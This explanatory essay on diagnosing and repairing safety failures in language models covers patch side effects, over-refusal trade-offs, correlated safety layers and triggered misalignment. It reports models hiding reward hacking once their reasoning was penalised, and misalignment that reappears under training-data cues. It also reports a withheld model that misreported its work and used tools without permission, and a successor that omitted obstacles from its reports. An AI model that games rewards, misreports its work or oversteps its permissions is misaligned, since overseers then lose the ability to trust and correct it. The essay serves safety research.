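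The analogy fails in other respects. Errors in the funnel experiment have a direction, so correcting for a chance error to the left causes an equal error to the right. Most safety failures have no such opposite, and a patch made in response to a chance failure on fraud may have no effect on the fraud rate. The cut-off of one half also applies to the funnel experiment and has no special meaning for a model. Moving the funnel leaves the marble and the paper unchanged, but patching a model can change weights or activations that many other behaviours depend on. The analogy explains why a patch can be futile, but researchers have had to measure patched models to find out what damage a patch does elsewhere.

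### Patches that miss close variants

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected failures so that others could try to repair them. They gave 15,314 prompts to eight open models and kept the 50 most serious confirmed failures from each model. For four of the models, they then added 19 harmful variants of each failure's prompt, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. All four patching methods they tested push a model's activations towards refusal while it runs, so the results may not carry over to patches that retrain the model.

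Before patching, the models refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful prompts, counting both the originals and their variants. Every original prompt had succeeded, but rewording alone was sometimes enough to bring the refusal back. After patching, the models refused between 58.5% and 95.6% of them, depending on the model and the method.

Those figures probably overstate the remaining danger, because the automated judge missed 11 of the 78 refusals that people had identified in a sample, and some replies that were not refusals may have been useless to a criminal. The figures still give teams a reason to test a patch on reworded prompts, since rerunning only the prompts in the failure log won't show whether the patch works when an attacker changes the wording.

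Software has the same problem, and it is better documented there. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) examined 25,113 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in open-source software and found 1,646 that had more than one patch. Many of these needed separate patches only because the faulty code existed in several versions of a program, but in 641 cases, about 2.6% of all the vulnerabilities, an earlier fix was incomplete. This count leaves out incomplete fixes that nobody has noticed.

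In one case, a Linux file system read a number from disk without checking its size. The first patch addressed the reported symptom by rejecting any number above a maximum. However, the program stored the number in a format that allowed negative values, so a sufficiently large number wrapped round to a negative one and passed the check. The developers fixed the underlying cause 18 days later by correcting the storage format.

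A programmer can inspect the line of code that caused a fault, but the harmful variants of a prompt to a language model have no definite boundary. Tests of close variants therefore can't cover them all, and can only show how quickly the patch loses its effect as the wording changes.

### Patches that catch harmless requests

Canesse and colleagues also wrote ten harmless neighbours for each failure. Five kept the structure of the harmful request but changed its purpose, and five used the same alarming words innocently. For example, if the harmful request was for ways to silence a pistol with household materials, one neighbour might be a request for ways to quieten a washing machine with the same materials, and another might be a question about the law on silencers.

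CAST is a patching method that steers a model towards refusal only when its activations match certain patterns. It shows how easily MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, can miss the damage a patch does.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after CAST | Harmless neighbours answered, before and after CAST | Change in MMLU score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.07 |
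| Gemma 4B | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% | −0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 67.5% | 99.2% → 91.4% | −1.16 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1% → 82.5% | 98.6% → 82.4% | −3.44 |

MMLU scores fell by about half a point or less on Llama and Gemma, but the share of harmless neighbouring prompts that the models answered fell by 26.3 and 22.0 points, respectively. A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the patch did almost no harm. The small drop in MMLU is unsurprising, because few of its questions resemble a request for help with a weapon.

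A general test is still useful, though. AdaSteer, a method that adjusts how strongly it steers the model according to how harmful a request seems, lowered Mistral's score by only 3.2 points on the harmless neighbours but by nearly 12 on MMLU. Damage can appear near the repaired failure, far from it or in both places, and the table shows no reliable relation between nearby and distant damage.

The neighbours also show which features of a prompt trigger a patch. On Llama, a third method, AlphaSteer, seldom refused harmless prompts for containing alarming words, but often refused those structured like a harmful request. CAST responded more to structure in Llama and more to words in Gemma. The least selective method, AST, steers every prompt towards refusal, and with it Gemma answered only 28.4% of the harmless neighbours.

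### Trading one failure for another

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A simplified example shows why a patch may increase it. Suppose a language model gives every request a harm score and refuses any request above a threshold. Scores average 0 for harmless requests that look suspicious and 2 for harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

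| Average score of harmful requests | Threshold | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 more than halves the harmful replies but nearly doubles the needless refusals. In the last row, more accurate separation of the two kinds of request reduces harmful replies by the same amount and also reduces needless refusals.

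Existing models seem to differ partly in their threshold for refusing. Across 134 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Squaring these correlations gives 0.45 to 0.59, so roughly half of the variation on one kind of test is associated with opposite variation on the other. The study compares finished models from many developers and doesn't measure the effect of any particular patch.

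The PatchBench results come closer to that. Under the threshold model, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

d = z(share of harmful requests refused) + z(share of harmless requests answered),

where z(x) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share x of the area to its left. For unpatched Llama the two terms are −0.49 and 1.90, which gives a d of 1.41. Moving the threshold changes both terms and leaves d as it was.

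| Model | d before patching | d with CAST | d with AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 1.41 | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| Gemma 4B | 1.35 | 0.95 | 2.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.95 | 1.82 | 2.35 |
| Qwen 3B | 1.95 | 1.87 | 3.01 |

By this rough measure, CAST did little more than lower the threshold, and it also made Gemma worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. AlphaSteer made all four models better at telling them apart, so a patch doesn't have to trade one failure for the other. But it also lowered MMLU scores by 2.5 to 10.3 points. Both methods look better here than they should, because the test used prompts that the unpatched models had already failed, which lowers the starting value of d.

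If a patch for fraud lowers the model's threshold for refusing requests of any kind, the model will give fewer harmful replies about weapons, self-harm and every other topic. A developer reading the table of failures may conclude that the patch has repaired a shared weakness. A test set of only harmful requests can't show whether the model has become better at judging what to refuse or refuses more of everything.

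### Failures that stop being visible

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good grade without properly doing the task. Penalising any mention of a shortcut might seem a natural patch.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses an existing training run to see what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

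If the 26% rise reflects a rise in the number of hacks, the change looks like this for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only a tenth. Hacking terms fell much more, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it did mention. Someone who searched the reasoning for those terms would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was getting worse.

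This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run without this pressure, the frequency of hacking terms stayed about the same throughout, which supports Google's explanation that the pressure made these terms disappear.

### Repairs that hide emergent misalignment

A repair can also confine bad behaviour to situations that the tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three proposed remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad training examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and rewriting the prompts in the bad examples so that the behaviour seems acceptable.

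Dubiński and colleagues asked the repaired models the same eight general questions twice, first plainly and then with something added that resembled the bad training data. For models whose training included insecure code, the addition was often only an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from the training data |
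|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code first, then 10,000 good chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users request for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing even a small share of good examples into the training data made the general test look clean, but cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly changed the answers to prompts with the cue. Training on good examples afterwards worked far better, leaving a 0.41% rate of bad answers to those prompts. That is still about ten times the rate on plain questions, but it is so low that a tester would need about 730 prompts with the right cue to have a 95% chance of seeing even one bad answer.

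The last row qualifies an earlier result from Betley and colleagues, who used insecure code for teaching as a control and found no broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found some in GPT-4.1 when the question mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

The cue can also be an everyday topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed poisonous recipes for fish dishes with safe recipes for other dishes. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user who was bored on a road trip.

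Rewriting the training prompts, which researchers call inoculation prompting, can leave a hidden behaviour that is stronger than the original problem. After GPT-4.1 was trained on a dataset that answered personal questions as Adolf Hitler would have, the resulting models gave Hitler's name as their own in 31% of replies. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training brought this rate close to zero in nine of ten training runs. But when Dubiński and colleagues gave those nine models the instruction again, they gave Hitler's name in nearly all their replies. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the name back in a substantial share of replies. The effect varied greatly from run to run, and far fewer prompts triggered the behaviour in models trained with a different inoculation prompt.

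Dubiński and colleagues still consider these repairs worth using, because they often remove misalignment from ordinary conversations and reduce it elsewhere. But a developer can misread the results. Before the repair, failures appear on many topics, which suggests a systemic weakness. Afterwards, a table sorted by topic shows almost no failures, while one sorted by format may show a spike on requests for Python text. A developer who saw that spike would probably diagnose a local defect in coding and might write a patch that hides the problem further. Someone who knows the history of the training data can avoid this mistake by including cues from that data in the tests.

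### Patches that cause failures of their own

A patch is a small training run on narrow data, so it can cause a new problem. In the software study, Qi, Li and Wang counted 119 vulnerabilities where a fix had introduced new bugs.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that even changing a single fact, which looks like the safest kind of update, can backfire. They trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B to assert a false outcome for one of 12 recent events. Some copies became broadly misaligned, although the training data contained nothing harmful. Excluding one fact about Pluto, misalignment had a correlation of 0.96 with how strongly the model still represented the true outcome internally. Training on a coherent story in which the false outcome had happened caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

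Filters would not have given a warning, since two automated checks for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, compared with at least 76% of each dataset of bad medical or financial advice. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a true update could have the same effect if it contradicts what a model learned earlier, because the model cannot detect that the world has changed. They tested only false facts, so this remains a conjecture. The possibility matters because developers often patch factual errors and seldom test for misalignment afterwards.

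Safety instructions can also backfire. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten AI agents and told some of them to follow safety principles. As the share of instructed agents rose, an index of unhealthy group behaviour fell sharply in English but rose in Japanese. The Japanese result was statistically weak (p = 0.038) and did not hold across other model families. It is mainly a reason to test a patched model in every language people will use it in.

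### When a patch is the right response

Patching can still be the right choice. If a model fails half of its self-harm tests, fails the same prompts on every run and does well on everything else, the defect is persistent and local, and leaving it alone would be worse than patching it. The patch can also be reasonably precise. AlphaSteer raised Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests and their variants from 40.1% to 92.5%, while the share of similar but harmless requests it answered fell only from 98.6% to 94.2%.

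Preventing severe harm can justify even a patch that causes many needless refusals. CAST raised Llama's refusal rate by about 50 percentage points on harmful requests and about 26 points on similar harmless ones. If users send b of these harmless requests for every harmful one, the patch causes about 0.26b needless refusals for every 0.50 harmful replies it prevents. It is worth using if a harmful reply is at least 0.52b times as bad as a needless refusal. When b is 1,000, that threshold is about 520. Usable instructions for a nerve agent would easily exceed it, but an offensive joke would not.

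Repairing a training method can take months, and a patch can help in the meantime. Software vendors often face the same choice, and some release a workaround first. Qi, Li and Wang describe a flaw in an online learning system that let attackers upload dangerous files. The vendor first blocked access to the folders where such files ended up, which left the cause in place but gave the vendor time to remove it. Sixteen days later, it released a version that filtered the uploads themselves.

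Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, give rapid patching a permanent role. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer with six safeguards:

- training the model to refuse
- checking customers' identities
- filtering requests and replies
- banning accounts
- paying for reports of jailbreaks
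- patching

The developer collects new jailbreaks from the filters, the internet and the paid reports, adds them to the training data, and updates both the model and the filters every 24 hours. If the estimated risk approaches an agreed limit, the developer has about a month to lower it by strengthening safeguards or, in the extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues chose one month as a placeholder.

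In such a scheme, patches shorten the time each jailbreak works, so they don't have to make jailbreaks impossible. Suppose an attacker needs T hours to find a jailbreak, which then works for L hours before a patch stops it. An attacker who keeps searching has a working jailbreak for a fraction L/(T + L) of the time. If finding one takes 48 hours, that fraction is 94% when the developer patches once a month and 33% when the developer patches every day.

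The benefit of fast patching disappears if each patch blocks only the exact attack somebody reported. If the attacker can reword a blocked jailbreak in two hours, daily patches leave a working one available 92% of the time.

Daily patching also leaves little time to look for side effects, which can accumulate. If each patch made the model refuse 0.1% of the harmless requests it still answered, after a year of daily patches it would refuse about 31% of the harmless requests it originally answered. Canesse and colleagues measured the damage around one failure at a time and left the build-up over many repairs for future work. Qi, Li and Wang point out that a workaround can keep disrupting normal use after the formal fix has made it unnecessary. A developer who patches every day would similarly need to remove old patches once a broader repair has replaced them.

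## Missing structural safeguards and how to check the diagnosis

A broader repair usually means adding or strengthening a structural safeguard, a protection that acts on all categories, such as a training method, an output filter or a permission rule. This repair takes more work than a patch and changes more of the model's behaviour, so a developer needs stronger evidence for it than a table in which failures look evenly spread across categories. A small experiment can often provide that evidence before the developer commits to the full repair.

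### When an even spread points to a missing safeguard

Model A fails about 6% of its tests, spread evenly over ten categories. Before its developer blames a missing safeguard, four conditions should hold:

- The rates are comparable, because testers used the same attack techniques and the same number of attempts on every topic.
- There are enough prompts to show that every category lies within a margin the team chose beforehand.
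- The evenness survives sorting by another axis, such as language or phrasing.
- All ten categories depend on some component that could plausibly fail this often.

Sorting failures by something other than topic can also reveal a simpler repair. If Model A fails 30% of past-tense requests and no others, and a fifth of the prompts on every topic are in the past tense, every topic will have a 6% failure rate. Training on past-tense requests may then be enough to fix the failures across all topics.

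The model's training history often suggests which component to suspect. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared 32 open models and found that those distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its answers) were consistently less safe than the models they started from. If a model's failures rise in every category after a training stage like distillation, that stage is a more likely cause than several unrelated gaps appearing at the same time.

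### Ruling out the rival explanations

A model's failure rates may be similar across topics because testers chose prompts of similar difficulty for each one, for example by keeping prompts that an earlier model failed about half the time. To check this, the developer can run comparable models on the same prompts. If those models also fail at similar rates across topics, the prompts may be the cause, although a weakness shared across the industry would produce the same result. Testing with new prompts from people who haven't seen the old ones helps to distinguish these two explanations.

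Judge error is easier to check. Suppose the automated judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies in every category. An observed rate of 6% corresponds to a true rate of about 1.2%. If people read Model A's 120 flagged replies, they will find only about 21 real failures. That is about two per category, too few to support any conclusion about how evenly the failures are spread.

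Many small, separate defects are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because no test of the table can do so. The developer has to change something and see which failures are affected.

### Training on some categories and testing the others

The developer can train a copy of Model A on extra safety examples from five of the ten categories, then test all ten with new prompts. If one weak component affects all ten and the training strengthens it, failures should also decrease in the five untrained categories. If the gaps are separate, only the five trained categories should improve. A second copy, trained on the same number of harmless examples, shows how much extra training of any kind changes the results.

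It helps to combine the held-out categories, because a fall from 6% to 3% in one category of 200 prompts is only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be luck. Across five such categories combined, the same fall is 3.2 standard errors.

Categories overlap, so examples of a held-out topic can end up in the training set. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) guards against this in experiments that use one harm category to decide which parts of a model to remove, then test the model on another category. A language model labels each request with every category that fits. The researchers keep only the requests that belong to the first category and not the second, check them by hand, and remove any overlap from the test set too.

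Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the held-out test in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They took a version of Mistral 7B that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training, and trained copies of it on 500 helpfulness examples and 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. The harassment set excluded examples that also concerned weapons, and the illegal-acts set excluded misinformation.

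The narrowly trained copies were significantly safer than the original, both on a general safety benchmark and in the categories the researchers had filtered out. This happened with all four sets of ethical principles Del Pinal and colleagues used to write the example answers. However, a model with no safety training may have to learn the general idea of declining harmful requests, and it can learn that from any category. Model A already refuses 94% of the time, so what it still lacks may be more specific.

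Another comparison shows how much an improved training method helps in categories with little data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports the rate of harmful replies in each category for its standard and staged methods, pooled over three models.

| Harm categories | Share of training examples | Harmful replies, standard method | Harmful replies, staged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
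| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| All categories with under 5% of the examples | 14.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All categories with 5% or more | 86.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

The staged method cut harmful replies by about three-quarters in both groups, which is what we would expect from a change to something that all the categories share. But the thinly covered categories still failed 1.7 times as often as the others, so a better method did not make up for missing examples. (Those categories may also be harder, and having few examples is not the same as having none.)

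The staged method removed three-quarters of the failures but hardly changed their distribution. Weighted by their share of the test prompts, the thinly covered categories produced about 53% of the harmful replies under the standard method and 52% under the staged one. A Pareto chart of the two groups of categories would therefore look almost the same under either method.

### Changing the suspected component

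A more direct test is to change the suspected component itself. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, suspected that the fault lay in how models organise moral concepts. In 18 of the 23 models they examined, the internal representations of care and harm were more alike than opposed. They used 251,334 human moral judgements to train four models to arrange everyday actions internally as people do, without rewarding or penalising any reply. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same judgements with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that teaches a model to prefer one reply over another.

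The table shows how often attacks succeeded on HarmBench.

| Model | Before | After training the representations | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 14.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.5% | 13.3% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.0% | 13.7% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 1.3% | 6.0% |

The judgements concerned everyday behaviour, so the gains had to carry over from a different kind of material. In a separate test of 27 attack techniques, training the representations made 19 to 23 of the techniques less successful, depending on the model. Over 21 measurements during the training of Qwen3-8B, the match between the model's representations and human judgements accounted for 86% of the variation in attack success.

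Some of the improvement may have other causes. When Li and colleagues shuffled the judgements among the actions, the training still produced about a fifth of the gain on Qwen3-8B. The Qwen models also began to refuse more harmless requests, and lost between 0.4 and 4.6 points on a test that balances refusals of harmful and harmless requests, so part of their gain may come from refusing more readily. A greater readiness to refuse can't explain the result for gpt-oss-20b, whose score on the same test rose from 54 to 89 while attacks became less successful.

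The copies trained with DPO learned to judge actions correctly about 69% to 78% of the time, yet became easier to attack. A repair can therefore succeed on its own training task without changing the component that matters. If the held-out categories don't improve, the developer should try a second training method before concluding that the gaps are separate.

Removing a component can also be informative, as when Nadaf erased a persona subspace during bad training and the misaligned answers disappeared. Adding a safeguard is less informative. Suppose an output filter catches 90% of harmful replies on every topic. Model A's failure rate would fall from 6% to 0.6% whether the failures had one cause or ten. This would show that the filter is worth having, which may be all the developer needs to decide about release, but not why the model fails.

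### Rechecking every category and reading the results

After any change, the next step is to retest every category, along with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, since patches can have side effects on both. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports such a check at OpenAI, for a method that trains models to give safe replies rather than choose between complying and refusing. In controlled experiments, safety improved or held steady in all four groups of harmful topics, and the safe replies became more helpful. More than half of the safety prompts belonged to one group, illicit activity, so an overall average could have hidden a decline in a smaller group.

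The table shows what a held-out test would suggest about the three example models. Model B fails 33% of the time in one category and 3% in each of the others, while Model C fails at the same rate in that category but 6% of the time elsewhere.

| Model | Categories to train on | If held-out failures also fall | If held-out failures stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any five of the ten | One weakness probably affects all ten, so a change to the shared component is worth its cost | The gaps may be separate, so patch them or add a filter if a second training method also fails to transfer |
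| B | The one at 33% | The spike may be the most visible part of a weakness that other categories share | The defect is probably local, and a patch is enough |
| C | The one at 33% | One weakness may explain both the spike and much of the 6% elsewhere | The model probably has a local defect and a separate problem, so patch the spike and then test the rest as for Model A |

These readings apply only if failures become less common in the trained categories, since otherwise the repair hasn't worked and the held-out results mean little. The model must also still answer harmless requests as often as before, which makes it unlikely that a stricter refusal threshold explains the drop.

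Partial transfer is probably the most common outcome. If Model A's failure rate falls from 6% to 1% in the trained categories and from 6% to 4% in the held-out ones, 40% of the improvement carried over. That fits a mixture of a shared weakness and local gaps, so the developer may need both kinds of repair. The test is also worth repeating with different categories held out, because training on harassment could reduce hate speech failures simply through the similarity of the two topics.

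### Why extra layers help less when they fail together

Few developers rely on a single safeguard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, for example, describes a "defense in depth" that combines model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Another layer helps to the extent that it catches failures the existing layers miss.

If three layers each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats every layer at once, and that the rest are independent. If each layer fails with probability Q, the probability that all n layers fail together is approximately

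βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ.

With Q = 0.1, β = 0.2 and three layers, the first term is 2% and the second is 0.08³, or about 0.05%. The total is about 2%, twenty times the figure for independent layers.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two layers | Three layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | One in ten billion |
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 0.59% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.05% | 2% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

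The total cannot fall below βQ, however many layers the developer adds. With three layers and β at 0.2, halving the share of common failures lowers the total to about 1.1%, compared with 1.0% from halving every layer's failure rate. A developer with several layers may therefore gain more from finding out why they fail together than from adding another.

The model is a simplification, since a real cause might defeat two layers and leave the third working. Layers can also fail together because some requests are hard for all of them. Suppose every layer catches all of the easier half of harmful requests, and each independently misses 20% of the harder half. Each layer then fails on 10% of requests overall, but all three fail together on 0.4%, four times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

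*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found such overlap in real safeguards. Of 21 pairs of safety monitors, 15 missed harmful requests together more often than they would have if their misses were independent. When all seven monitors combined were allowed only as many false alarms as a single monitor, they did worse than the best one alone.

A developer can estimate β by running every layer on the same harmful requests. In normal use, a request that the first layer blocks never reaches the others, so developers can't tell from production logs which failures overlap. When each of three layers misses 100 of 1,000 requests, about one request would get past all three if the layers failed independently. If about 20 do, β is roughly 0.2.

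The expected benefit of an output filter for Model A needs the same correction. The 0.6% figure is based on the filter catching 90% of the harmful replies that get past refusal training. If those replies are unusually hard to recognise and the filter catches only half of them, the failure rate falls only to 3%.

### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

The same concern applies to the techniques developers might use to align more advanced AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing to keep a system safe. The analysis rests on arguments from the literature, not measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory and uncertain.

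They found the most overlap among the techniques that are easiest to adopt, which are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. By their assessment, all three are vulnerable to five of the seven conditions:

- capabilities that grow very large or jump suddenly
- deception that emerges early in training
- emergent misalignment
- tasks that are about as hard to evaluate as to perform
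- dangerous generalization from alignment training

Using all three together would leave those five conditions uncovered. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which edits a model's internal representations, share only the last. Dung and Mai therefore think combining these two is promising, if they prove compatible. Dangerous generalization is the closest thing in their table to a common cause, since six of the seven techniques are prone to it.

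The entries are mostly yes or no, so nobody can calculate a β from them, and some are open to dispute. Dung and Mai count iterated amplification among the techniques with the fewest failure modes. In this technique, a person breaks hard tasks into parts for AI systems to learn, but Dung and Mai write that the systems working on those parts might deceive people or collude. They expect representation engineering to protect against emergent misalignment, but erasing Nadaf's persona subspace after training removed only about a third of the misaligned answers.

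### Weighing failures by severity

The analysis so far has counted every failure equally, but a developer deciding what to repair first also needs to consider how much harm each failure could do. A less frequent failure may need repair first if it could do more harm.

Suppose one of ten categories concerns nerve agents, and each category has 200 tests. The developer judges a failure in the nerve agent category to be 1,000 times as harmful as a failure in any other. The table gives the total harm, counting a failure in any of the other nine categories as one unit.

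| Model | Failures | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, with 12 failures on nerve agents | 120 | 12,108 |
| Model B, with its spike on nerve agents | 120 | 66,054 |
| Model B, with its spike in another category | 120 | 6,114 |
| A model that fails 30% of the time in the nine ordinary categories and never on nerve agents | 540 | 540 |
| A model that fails six times on nerve agents and never elsewhere | 6 | 6,000 |

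The last model has a local defect that affects only 3% of the tests in one category, yet it does eleven times as much harm as the model with 540 minor failures. An evenly spread 30% failure rate is a sign that something is badly wrong in the development process, and the developer should investigate it. But it should fix the nerve-agent defect first, even if the only quick repair is a crude filter that also blocks some legitimate chemistry.

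Even if testing finds no failures on nerve agents, the true failure rate could be about 1.5%. That would average three failures per 200 requests, or 3,000 units of harm, which is more than the harm from all 540 minor failures. Further testing of the catastrophic category may therefore be more useful than measuring the other categories precisely.

Nobody can measure a factor like 1,000 exactly, and real requests are not spread equally over categories. A team can multiply by each category's expected use and try several values for the factor. If the same repair comes first whether the factor is 100 or 10,000, the team doesn't need to agree on the exact number.

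### Holding back a whole model: GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also decline to release a model without knowing why it fails. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

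We can't tell from the two named areas whether the model had two local defects or one systemic weakness. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks during training could plausibly encourage both kinds of behaviour, but this is a conjecture. OpenAI could test it by training a copy of the model on honest reporting of its actions only, then measuring whether the copy also oversteps less often.

OpenAI didn't need that answer to withhold the model. The decision concerned a model it already had, so in Deming's terms it was closer to an enumerative decision, like a buyer rejecting a shipload of ore. Zeff reported that OpenAI would concentrate on making future models safer, which is an analytic problem where the cause matters.

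GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles the honesty problem in GPT-6.1, though that doesn't establish a common cause. OpenAI also adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the model became less resistant to jailbreaks. That kind of change could affect many topics at once, so it calls for retesting every category, as well as harmless requests.
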